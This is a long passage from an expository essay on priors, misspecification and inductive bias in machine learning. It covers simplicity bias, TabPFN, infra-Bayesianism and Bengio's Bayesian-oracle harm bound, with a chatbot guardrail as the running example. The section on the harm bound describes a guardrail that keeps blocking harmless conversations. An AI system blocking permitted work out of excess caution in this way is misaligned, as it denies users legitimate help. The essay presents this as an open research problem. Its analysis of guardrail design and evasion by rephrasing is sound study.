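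Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, were able to weaken the bias toward simple functions in some networks. These networks had ten layers of 40 units and took seven binary inputs, which have 128 possible combinations and allow 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method shortened the list of its 128 outputs. They drew the weights 100 million times from a bell curve with a spread of 1, and again with larger spreads up to 8. With large weights, this kind of network becomes chaotic and favors simple functions less.

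Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the prior of each function halves with each bit, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the prior falls only half as fast, the 100-bit functions together are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as probable as the 50-bit ones together. The measured priors are consistent with this. At a spread of 1, the total was nearly the same at every level of complexity, and at a spread of 8, complex functions had almost all of the probability.

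Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors, and they typically learned functions more complex than the correct one. The networks with the stronger bias typically learned functions that were too simple. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit did no better than chance.

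Larger starting weights might also have disrupted training. To check this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior they had measured by the likelihood and compared the resulting posterior with the functions that the trained networks had found. The two agreed closely for both spreads of starting weights, which suggests that the prior accounts for most of the difference. Larger starting weights again led to worse predictions in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs, though these networks were too big for the full Bayesian calculation.

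The experiment is good evidence that a prior nobody wrote down can determine how well a network predicts. It doesn't show that this prior explains the success of today's large language models. Mingard and colleagues think models such as GPT-4 probably owe much of their success to preferences that training adds, and they leave open how those preferences arise.

### When the simpler solution is worse

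Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks have such a bias but deny that calling it Occam's razor explains why they predict well. Statistical learning theory does support one kind of simplicity, that of a limited class of functions. If a learner chooses from a sufficiently limited class, its error on new cases will probably be close to its error on the training data. This result concerns the class as a whole, so it would hold even for a small class of very complicated functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions, and how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, preferring simple functions is a substantive assumption about the problem, which they suggest may often be true because of how people collect and organize data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether it is useful to treat a network's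 prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's, since almost any prior is a simplicity prior in some language.

Mingard and colleagues partly agree, since they attribute networks' success to a match between the bias and the structure of the data. They also found similar results with other measures of complexity. But they had to list the 128 inputs in some order before compressing the outputs, and a scrambled order would make many of their simple functions look complex.

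For some problems, a designer may want a bias against simple solutions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades probably relies on a superficial cue, which will fail when conditions change. It proposes using a small network to detect such shortcuts.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, show how Bayes' rule itself can select a simpler solution that fits the data less well. They compare two regions in the space of possible weights, one around a simple solution and one around a more accurate but complex one. With n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

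log odds for the simple solution = Δλ × log n − Δℓ × n

Here Δℓ is the simple solution's extra error per example, and Δλ is how much lower its complexity is. Complexity in this formula reflects how precisely the weights have to be set. The weights of a simple solution can vary more, so it gets more of the posterior even if the prior is uniform over weights. This advantage grows only with the logarithm of n, while the penalty for the extra error grows with n, so the more accurate solution eventually gets more of the posterior.

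The posterior may need many examples before it favors a complex rule over a simple, less accurate one. Suppose a guardrail can learn a simple rule that blocks conversations mentioning self-harm, or a complex one that also detects growing dependence. If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.001, the posterior favors the simple rule until there are about 117,000 examples. If dependence is ten times rarer in the data, Δℓ falls to 0.0001, and the posterior favors the simple rule until there are about 1.4 million. The rarer a harm is in the training data, the more examples it can take before the posterior favors a rule that detects it.

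Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a network might learn a simplified version of human values in this way. Their evidence that real training behaves like the formula comes from small networks that learned to continue numerical patterns, first approaching a simple solution and later moving to a more complex one. But the simple solution was the one that worked on new problems, and the complex one had memorized the training examples. They also acknowledge that SGD is not Bayesian inference. They explain how a bias towards simplicity could lead to bad values but give no example of this happening.

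### Cold posteriors

Bayesian neural networks are an attempt to follow Bayes' rule more directly. They average over many settings of the weights, using a prior that the designer writes down, usually a bell curve for each weight. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that these networks predict better if the posterior is made more confident than Bayes' rule prescribes. The researchers raised the posterior to the power 1/T, with a "temperature" T below 1, and rescaled it to add up to 1. For example, if two theories have posteriors of 80% and 20%, a temperature of one half squares both numbers, and rescaling gives 94% and 6%. The improvement is called the cold posterior effect.

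The finding was awkward because no such correction should help, on average, if the prior and the likelihood are right. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) notes that designers often choose a bell curve for the prior because it makes the calculation manageable. It is hard to see from the formula what that choice implies about functions.

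Later work found other causes. Aitchison's *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) pointed to how the data were selected. Suppose the makers of a dataset keep an image only if three people independently give it the same label. If each person chooses a particular label with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³, but the usual likelihood counts this as p. Lowering the temperature partly corrects for this. Others blamed data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each image, such as mirror images. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), the effect disappeared in one study when the researchers turned augmentation off.

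*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) tested these explanations separately. Artificial selection of the data, augmentation and a bad prior could each produce the effect alone, but a real, carefully selected dataset didn't show it. The paper concludes that the effect is unlikely to have a single cause or a simple fix. This makes it harder to correct a network's prior by looking at its predictions, because underconfident predictions may mean that the prior is wrong or that the likelihood leaves out how people chose the data.

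### A prior written as synthetic data

*TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced a network that fills in missing entries in tables of up to 1,000 rows. The network is a clear working example of a designer choosing the prior for a neural predictor. Its prior is a program that generates artificial datasets, rather than a formula. The program draws a random theory of how the columns are related, uses it to produce a table, and hides some of the entries. The network trains on millions of these tables, learning to predict the hidden entries from the rest.

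This training approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose the program generates the coins from the first section, of which one in a thousand has two heads, and the network sees ten heads in a row. Among all the generated coins that start this way, about 75% land heads on the next toss. Training penalizes any other prediction more on average, so the network learns to predict 75%, as Bayes' rule requires, without calculating a posterior. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the network does the heavy computation once, in training, and can then predict for any new dataset in a single step.

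The improved version in Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, generates each table as follows:

1. It draws the size of the table and the number of variables in a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which.
2. It builds the graph, sometimes in separate pieces, so that some columns have no bearing on the answer.
3. It gives each link a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise.
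4. It feeds random numbers into the graph, follows them through the links, and picks some variables as columns and one as the target.
5. It distorts some columns, rounds others into categories and removes some values, to imitate the flaws of real data.

Many of these steps reflect judgments about what real tables are like. The number of variables follows a log-uniform distribution, which is Jaynes's prior for an unknown length, between a chosen minimum and maximum. The 2022 paper defines simple theories as graphs with few variables and parameters, and notes that any notion of simplicity depends on a chosen criterion.

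On 29 classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, the 2025 version of TabPFN scored 0.939 on a scale where 1 is the best result for each dataset. CatBoost, a leading conventional method, scored 0.752, with both at their default settings. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and beat conventional methods tuned for four hours. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports leading results on tables of 10,000 to 100,000 rows, and Jäger, Erickson and colleagues have since released a further version, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

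The prior's contribution to this success is harder to determine. In 2022, half of the synthetic tables came from causal graphs and half from random neural networks. Hollmann and colleagues compared this mixture with the neural networks alone and attribute an improvement to the causal half. The 2025 version had a richer prior, but also a new architecture and about ten times as many synthetic tables, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the prior's effect. In a smaller test that changed only the data, further training on sine curves made the network more accurate on other sine curves, and the improvement was larger when the two sets were more similar.

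Changing the prior can also change which questions a network can learn to answer. *Use What You Know* (2026) introduces a prior that generates data about interventions, such as how a patient would respond if a doctor changed the dose. It points out that the usual priors for such networks don't generate this kind of data, even though many use causal graphs.

A prior written as a program can be inspected, but the trained network may not match it everywhere. Suppose a theory has a prior of one in a billion, which is roughly what a simplicity prior gives a 30-bit description. The theory has about a 10% chance of appearing even once among 100 million synthetic tables. The written prior is above zero, so enough evidence should favor the theory, but the network has probably never been trained on it. The network then has to generalize from other theories, so its predictions depend on the inductive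 bias that the written prior was supposed to replace. If the network is used as a guardrail, the theories missing from training could include those about the rare and serious harms it was built to catch.

TabPFN's prior describes which tables are likely, and its training doesn't penalize a missed harm more than a false alarm. As with the chatbot's guardrail, a cautious designer could hide her caution in the prior. If she generated two-headed coins twice as often as she believed they occur, the network would output 84% instead of 75% after ten heads. Someone reading the generating program could find the altered frequency but not the reason for it.

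### Testing the priors of language models

Nobody wrote a program to generate the text that language models learn from, so researchers have to infer the models' priors from their answers. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked three small models to work out how far a cipher had shifted each letter of a message along the alphabet. The messages were random letters, so a neutral answer would give each of the 26 shifts a probability of about 4%. All three models strongly preferred some shifts, in different patterns. One version of Google's Gemma 3 put much of its probability on a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the Caesar cipher, which traditionally uses a shift of three, may have influenced it.

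They then used questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, such as which of two people, one old and one young, had trouble with a phone. The model could choose the stereotyped person, the other person, or "unknown". A standard test reduces the answers to a single bias score, which can hide differences in how the model answers. The same Gemma model had similar scores for religion and disability. For religion, it mostly answered "unknown" and otherwise leaned towards the stereotype. For disability, it seldom answered "unknown" and guessed the stereotyped person in some cases and the other person in others.

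Cheng and colleagues use the word "prior" without assuming that the models use Bayes' rule. Because they chose questions with no relevant evidence, their estimate is essentially the average of the model's log odds over many prompts, pulled slightly towards equal probabilities. It describes what the model tends to answer without evidence, but they haven't yet tested whether the same prior predicts its answers once evidence is available. Other work covers cases where the evidence fits two rules. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that when examples could be sorted either by sentiment or by the presence of certain words, GPT models tended to use sentiment.

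A preference for stereotyped answers can harm people, but it doesn't show that a model treats any outcome as good. The preference might come from how often the training text pairs certain people with certain behavior. The models Cheng and colleagues tested had also been instruction-tuned, which is further training in which developers reward the kinds of answers they want. A model may answer "unknown" because the passage leaves the question open or because developers rewarded caution about such questions, and the estimated prior is the same either way.

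## The range of theories a world model can represent

A network with a single unit can't represent the rule "harmful if exactly one warning sign is present", so neither a better prior nor more data will lead it to that rule. Larger models can represent far more theories, but the correct one may still be missing. Realizability is the assumption that the model can represent the correct theory, and a model that can't is misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that in a model with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of a bad prior shrinks as data accumulate, but more data generally won't fix misspecification.

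In 1994 José-Miguel Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three kinds of problem. In a closed problem, such as the simulated slot machine with its 1,024 possible strings, one of the theories on the list is correct and the analyst doesn't know which. In a complete problem, the analyst has a theory she believes but leaves it off the list, perhaps because it is a climate simulation that takes weeks to run. In an open problem, no theory on the list is correct and she can't write down one that is. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) gives a lack of time or expertise as possible reasons. Modelling the whole world is surely an open problem, but using Bayes' rule means treating it as closed, because the posteriors of the listed theories always add up to 100%.

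### Cromwell's rule

Cromwell's rule is that only logical truths and falsehoods should be given a probability of exactly 1 or 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives the theory one chance in a million will change her mind if astronauts come back with samples of cheese, but no evidence will persuade someone who gives it no chance at all.

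A designer can easily give at least a small prior to every theory she has listed, but she can't do this for a theory nobody has thought of, because she has no description to attach the prior to. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that, in their experience, however many versions of a model they think of, there are always others they hadn't thought of and can't dismiss in advance.

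### When every theory is false

Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens to the posterior in a misspecified model. As independent observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the theory closest to the truth, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(T) = sum over all outcomes x of q(x) × log(q(x) / P(x | T))

Here q(x) is the true probability of x. The divergence is zero if the theory gives every outcome its true probability, and it is large if the theory gives little probability to things that happen often. Under fairly mild conditions, as Gelman and Shalizi explain, the posterior after n observations is roughly proportional to

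prior of T × exp(−n × (KL(T) − the smallest KL in the space))

Take a fair coin and a model with only two theories, that it lands heads 30% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergences are

KL(30%) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) = 0.087

KL(80%) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.223

The 30% theory is closer, and the expected log odds in its favor grow by the difference, about 0.136, with every toss. If the theories start with equal priors and 50 of the first 100 tosses land heads, the odds are about 800,000 to 1. The false 30% theory then has a posterior above 99.999%, and further tosses will tend to raise it, so anyone who saw only the posterior would think the theory was almost certainly true.

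If the two theories were 30% and 70%, they would be equally close to the truth, and the odds would depend only on the number of tails minus the number of heads. After 100 tosses this gap is typically about ten, which gives odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 for one theory or the other. But with a fair coin the gap keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the posterior keeps swinging forever from near-certainty in one false theory to near-certainty in the other.

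Kullback–Leibler divergence weights each outcome by how often it happens, which can be the wrong measure for a guardrail. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations with the chatbot does harm and that, independently, 60% of users return the next day. Theory A gets the return rate right but puts the risk of harm at one in a million. Theory B has the correct risk of harm and a return rate of 50%. A's divergence is 0.006 and B's is 0.020, so with equal priors, the expected log odds after 1,000 conversations correspond to odds of about 1.5 million to 1 for A. The model therefore settles on a theory that understates the risk of harm a thousandfold, because it predicts return visits better. If the designer had left return visits out of the data, the model would have settled on B.

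Berk's theorem also assumes that the observations come independently from a fixed source. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes what can happen without this assumption when a predictor applies Laplace's rule to coin tosses. If heads and tails alternate, the prediction settles at 50%, which is the best any constant rate can do. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the prediction never settles. At the end of each long run, the rule gives a probability of nearly 2/3 to that run's outcome, but the next run consists entirely of the other one.

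### A posterior that misses the closest theory

Misspecification can harm inference even when the hypothesis space contains a good approximation, though Berk's result might suggest otherwise. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) built a simple case in which the posterior moved away from a good approximation in the space. A shorter version appeared in a journal in 2017.

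A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. After heads, x was drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. After tails, x and y were both exactly zero. The theories were polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, and each wrongly assumed that the noise was the same size at every x, when half of the points had no noise. But the space contained the flat line y = 0, which had a substantial prior, gave the correct average of y at every x, and was the closest theory to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

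With 100 data points, the averaged prediction was a wiggly curve that partly followed the noise. In related experiments, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated theories as the sample grew. The noiseless points caused the failure, although they lie exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same method on the noisy points alone, it predicted well. An average of many wiggly curves can have little spread at x = 0 and a lot elsewhere, so it matches the uneven noise better than any single theory in the space. It therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, even though it predicts y less accurately.

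Their remedy is to weaken the effect of the data with an exponent η, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses η according to how well the resulting posterior predicts each data point from the earlier ones. In this case it chose about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, it did hardly any worse than ordinary Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen left open whether similar failures occur with real data.

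A learning rate below 1 makes the posterior less confident, but researchers improved Bayesian neural networks by making it more confident, so designers can't rely on one standard correction. A lower learning rate also doesn't add any theories to the space. In the coin example, η = 0.4 cuts the odds after 100 tosses from 800,000 to 1 to about 230 to 1, but they still favor a false theory and keep growing. Jewson also reviews methods that replace the likelihood with another measure of fit, such as one less sensitive to outliers. In a misspecified model, different measures can lead to different theories, so the designer has to decide which kinds of error matter.

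### A theory called "something else"

A designer can add one more theory, "something else", and give it a small prior. The statistician George Barnard pressed Leonard Savage on whether a Bayesian has to list every hypothesis, in an exchange that *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Savage replied that such a catch-all can always complete the list, but admitted that the probability of a particular observation given "something else" is likely to be "particularly vague".

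Bayes' rule needs a definite likelihood for the catch-all, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose the catch-all in the coin example has a prior of 1%, and the 30% and 80% theories share the rest equally. If the catch-all says that all sequences of heads and tails are equally likely, its posterior after 50 heads in 100 tosses is 99%. If it says that heads, tails and edge are equally likely on every toss, its posterior is about 3 in 10¹⁶. The first version has a high posterior only because it is equivalent to the missing fair-coin theory.

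Gelman and Shalizi warn that a catch-all would generally change the posterior substantially. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* argues that ignoring unknown theories is safe only under special conditions. One condition is certainty that none of them explains the phenomenon, which is hard to claim about theories nobody has thought of.

The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed representing the catch-all by a set of probability assignments, without choosing among them. A newly proposed theory gets its probability from the catch-all's share, and the odds among the old theories stay the same. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that predictions are then no longer guaranteed to merge with the truth, because people can keep inventing false theories to fit the data they already have. For example, after 20 coin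 tosses, the theory that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence has a likelihood of 1, compared with about one in a million for the theory that the coin is fair.

The 2021 paper restores a form of the guarantee by giving each new theory the same likelihood on past data as the model's own past predictions had, so a new theory gets no credit for fitting old data. This stops theories from gaining an advantage by being tailored to that data, but general relativity would also have received no credit for explaining the already known oddities in Mercury's orbit.

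### All computable theories

Solomonoff's prior needs no catch-all because it includes every theory that a program can compute, but no computer can search them all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a reasoner that is part of the world also can't hold an exact model of it, because the model would have to include both the reasoner and the model itself.

In some situations no correct theory is possible. In one of the paper's examples, a mapmaker has to draw the final route of a road, but the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else. Chatbot users create a milder version of the same problem when they find out what a guardrail blocks and rephrase their requests.

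A version of Solomonoff's error bound holds even if every theory is false. The total log score of a Bayesian average (the logarithm of the probability it gives the data) is at most log(1/w) lower than that of any theory in the average with prior w. But Grünwald and van Ommen's averaged curves did well on this score while predicting y badly. *Embedded Agency* lists other problems that can occur without realizability. The posterior may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of latent variables and causes may be wrong.

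The guarantee also requires w to be above zero, but in a large enough set of theories, w cannot be above zero for all of them. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes a set of theories for which every Bayesian average falls behind at a steady rate, while a different kind of predictor does not.

It is less clear how often a learner needs an exact model. In a comment under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a reader imagines two theories about how someone labels networks of points. In one, the label is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and in the other, it is the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner asks about a fully connected network, the first theory gives the total number of points and the second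 gives one, so a single question shows which theory is right. A reply calls such cases contrived and argues that a set of theories that people can specify and a machine can learn is extremely unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a theory can be a set of probability distributions, so it need not specify every probability exactly. The agent picks the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. For the coin, one theory might be that the chance of heads may change from toss to toss but always lies between 30% and 80%. A fair coin satisfies this theory.

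Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities can describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe how people will behave around it. Allowing such sets makes the realizability assumption much weaker but doesn't remove it, because the true environment must still satisfy at least one theory in the space. In the cases they solve, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to, or exceeds, the best worst-case reward possible under any theory the environment satisfies. They don't address how to compute the agent's decisions efficiently.

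A bet in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the advantage. Omega, an excellent predictor, asks Bob one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions. Bob wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so Bob expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega predicts his answers and, whenever it can, picks a question he will get wrong. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. His theories leave out the possibility that Omega's choice depends on whether he will be wrong. An infra-Bayesian whose set covers every way Omega might choose refuses the bet.

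In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a first working infra-Bayesian agent for small problems. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one that gave a point 30% of the time and one that gave a point 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a prior probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one and planned for the worse case.

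| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a bad prior, but its caution made it do worse when nearly all the worlds were safe. Every agent's hypothesis space included risky worlds, so the experiment tested the effect of a bad prior, not a missing theory. The infra-Bayesian agent was cautious only because the researchers had included risky worlds in its set. If they had also included worlds in which the other lever was the trap, the worst case would have been about equally bad for both levers.

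In another test, the chance of a payout could change at every step, between 30% and 70% for the first lever and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always chose the second lever because its minimum was higher, and would have done so however often the first paid out. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary might be controlling the payouts. The designer still has to decide how much an adversary could control. She also has to define which outcomes count as worse, and a system that only makes predictions isn't supposed to need that definition.

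### Checking the model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi hold that every model used in social science is false, so they don't try to include the true theory in the hypothesis space. They compare Bayesian inference to an employee whom the statistician has to supervise, because it assumes that one of its theories is exactly right and the statistician knows that none of them is. She therefore runs posterior predictive checks, simulating new datasets from the fitted model and looking for ways in which the real data differ from them.

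In the coin example, the model that allows only rates of 30% and 80% puts almost all its probability on 30% after 50 heads in 100 tosses. But if the statistician simulates sets of 100 tosses from its posterior, only about one set in 43,000 will contain 50 heads or more. The statistician can detect the problem this way without a rival theory or a prior for "something else". Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists at the start of the 20th century similarly knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

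Gelman and other colleagues used checks like this to study income and voting in the United States. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs showed that the model fitted badly, so they let the effect of income vary by state, without ever calculating the probability that either model was true. They found that the difference in voting between rich and poor people was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

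A check can miss any fault that the statistician doesn't test for. If heads and tails alternate strictly, the fair-coin theory passes a check on the number of heads but fails one on the number of switches between heads and tails. When a model fails a check, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to change. The statistician has to use judgment to choose the checks and revise the model, and both choices affect later predictions.

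### A bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues instead assume realizability and prove how much protection it gives. Their cautious rule ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts.

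Let w be the prior of the correct theory and δ the chance of failure the designer accepts. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the figure the guardrail uses.

The proof uses the fact that, when the correct theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior starts at 1/w and doesn't increase on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the stock had more than a 1 in 20 chance of rising to 20 times its price, buyers could expect to profit by selling when it did. Similarly, the chance that the inverse posterior ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the correct theory's posterior stays above δw, and therefore above α, and the guardrail always keeps the theory. This bound holds from the start, even if the observations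 aren't independent. The paper's other bound doesn't need α, but it requires independent observations and holds only after some unknown number of them.

The designer doesn't know w, because she doesn't know which theory is correct, so she has to decide how improbable a theory the guardrail should protect against. For a theory with a prior of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, α has to be below 0.5%. For a theory that takes 100 bits to describe, with the same chance of failure, a simplicity prior would require an α below 4 × 10⁻³².

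A smaller α keeps more theories, and any one of them can block an action by predicting harm. Suppose the chatbot's delayed-harm theory comes in 100 versions, in which harm starts at the 21st, 22nd, and so on up to the 120th conversation, and each version has a prior of 0.1%. The remaining 90% is split between "never harmful" and the uniform prior, as before. To limit the chance of failure to 5% for each version, α has to be below 0.005%. After 20 harmless conversations, the version in which harm starts at the 21st has a posterior of about 0.2%, so the guardrail keeps it. This version predicts that the next conversation is certain to be harmful, so the guardrail blocks it, although the averaged prediction of harm is only about 0.3%. The guardrail then keeps blocking, because a blocked conversation provides no new evidence.

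Bengio and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their slot-machine simulation. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was small and allowed frequent explosions when α was large. They list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior to the agent.

If the correct theory is outside the hypothesis space, w is zero. No α can then satisfy the condition, so the theorem gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, the posterior would still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the closest theory can badly understate the risk of harm, as theory A did because it was right about returning users. They hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, rather than a single theory that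 describes the whole world correctly. The 2024 paper leaves this as an open problem.

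## Concepts and latent variables

A model can represent a theory only if it has the concepts needed to state that theory, and people with different concepts can make different predictions from the same data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic demonstration in a 1955 book.

### Green, grue and natural kinds

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a future date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, so the evidence can't favor "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue". But the first theory predicts that an emerald first dug up in 2050 will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

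Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words are basic. Suppose "bleen" means examined before 2050 and blue, or not examined before then and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before 2050 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen". A simplicity prior can't settle whether to prefer "green" or "grue", because it favors whichever word is basic in its description language.

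Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have made predictions with "green" for thousands of years and never with "grue", so he recommended the word with the longer record. But anyone who had used "grue" all that time would have been right just as often. Entrenchment therefore gives a designer a workable rule based only on human habits.

Other philosophers appeal to natural kinds, groupings that reflect real similarities between things, as the chemical elements do. W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that people are born with a rough sense of similarity, and that natural selection shaped it because animals that generalized badly tended to die young. Science then corrects this sense, for example by grouping whales with mammals instead of fish. The evolutionary argument gives good reason to trust ordinary concepts of color or food, but less reason to trust concepts that apply to situations our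 ancestors never met, such as a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot.

The delayed-harm theory about the chatbot has the same form as the grue theory. It is the theory that all conversations are "steady", where a steady conversation is either among the first 25 and harmless, or later and harmful. But a designer shouldn't dismiss it the way everyone dismisses grue, because growing dependence could make later conversations harmful, while nobody knows of any process that would tie an emerald's color to the year of its discovery. A rule against all date-dependent concepts would exclude both theories, so she needs to know something about causes to tell them apart.

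### Variables and causes

The causal relations an analyst finds also depend on the variables she chooses. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol in 2004. It combines LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which doctors then believed lowered it. Suppose each extra unit of LDL causes 2 cases of heart disease per 1,000 people and each extra unit of HDL prevents 1. Raising total cholesterol by ten units then causes 20 cases per 1,000 if the increase is all LDL, prevents 10 if it is all HDL, and causes a net 5 if it is half of each. Total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease, however much data the analyst collects.

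Spirtes later examined what happens when an analyst replaces one set of variables with another that carries exactly the same information. Suppose the minutes people spend with the chatbot at night and during the day are unrelated, with standard deviations of 60 and 20 minutes across users. An analyst who records these two variables finds no link between them. A colleague instead records the total and the gap (night minutes minus day minutes). He can recover the analyst's figures exactly, since night minutes are half the sum of the total and the gap, and day minutes are half the difference. But the total and the gap have a correlation of (60² − 20²)/(60² + 20²), or 0.8, so a program that searches for causes would draw a connection between them.

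The philosopher James Woodward has proposed tests for choosing between such sets of variables. In his view, someone should be able to change each variable separately, with effects that don't depend on how she changes it. It should also be possible to set the variables to any combination of values. Night and day minutes pass this last test, but the total and the gap fail it because a user with a total of 30 minutes can't have a gap of 50. Woodward defends his tests as useful for causal reasoning and doesn't claim that they reveal nature's own categories. People with different means of changing the world may therefore have good reasons to choose different variables.

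### Latent variables that data cannot single out

Woodward's tests are harder to apply to latent variables, since nobody can observe or set them directly. Psychologists often infer them from test scores, for example by treating "verbal ability" as whatever several language tests have in common. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's complaint that researchers name these variables and then treat them as real. In his view, latent variables "will never be anything beyond what has been specified in the model".

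Suppose a model explains users' messages by two latent traits, loneliness and stress. The traits are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A second model uses these two variables instead:

overall distress = (loneliness + stress) / √2

relative loneliness = (loneliness − stress) / √2

The second model's variables are also independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the second model converts them back to the first model's variables before generating messages, it gives every possible message the same probability as the first, so no amount of data can show which model is right. But a change in loneliness alone changes both variables in the second model.

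Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem isn't limited to bell curves. They studied programs meant to find "disentangled" representations, in which each learned variable corresponds to one real factor, such as an object's color or position. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them all together that leave their joint distribution unchanged. One way is to rescale each variable so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the whole set as in the example above, and undo the rescaling. A program given only the observations can't distinguish the original variables from the mixture, so whatever representation it learns must be entangled with at least one of them.

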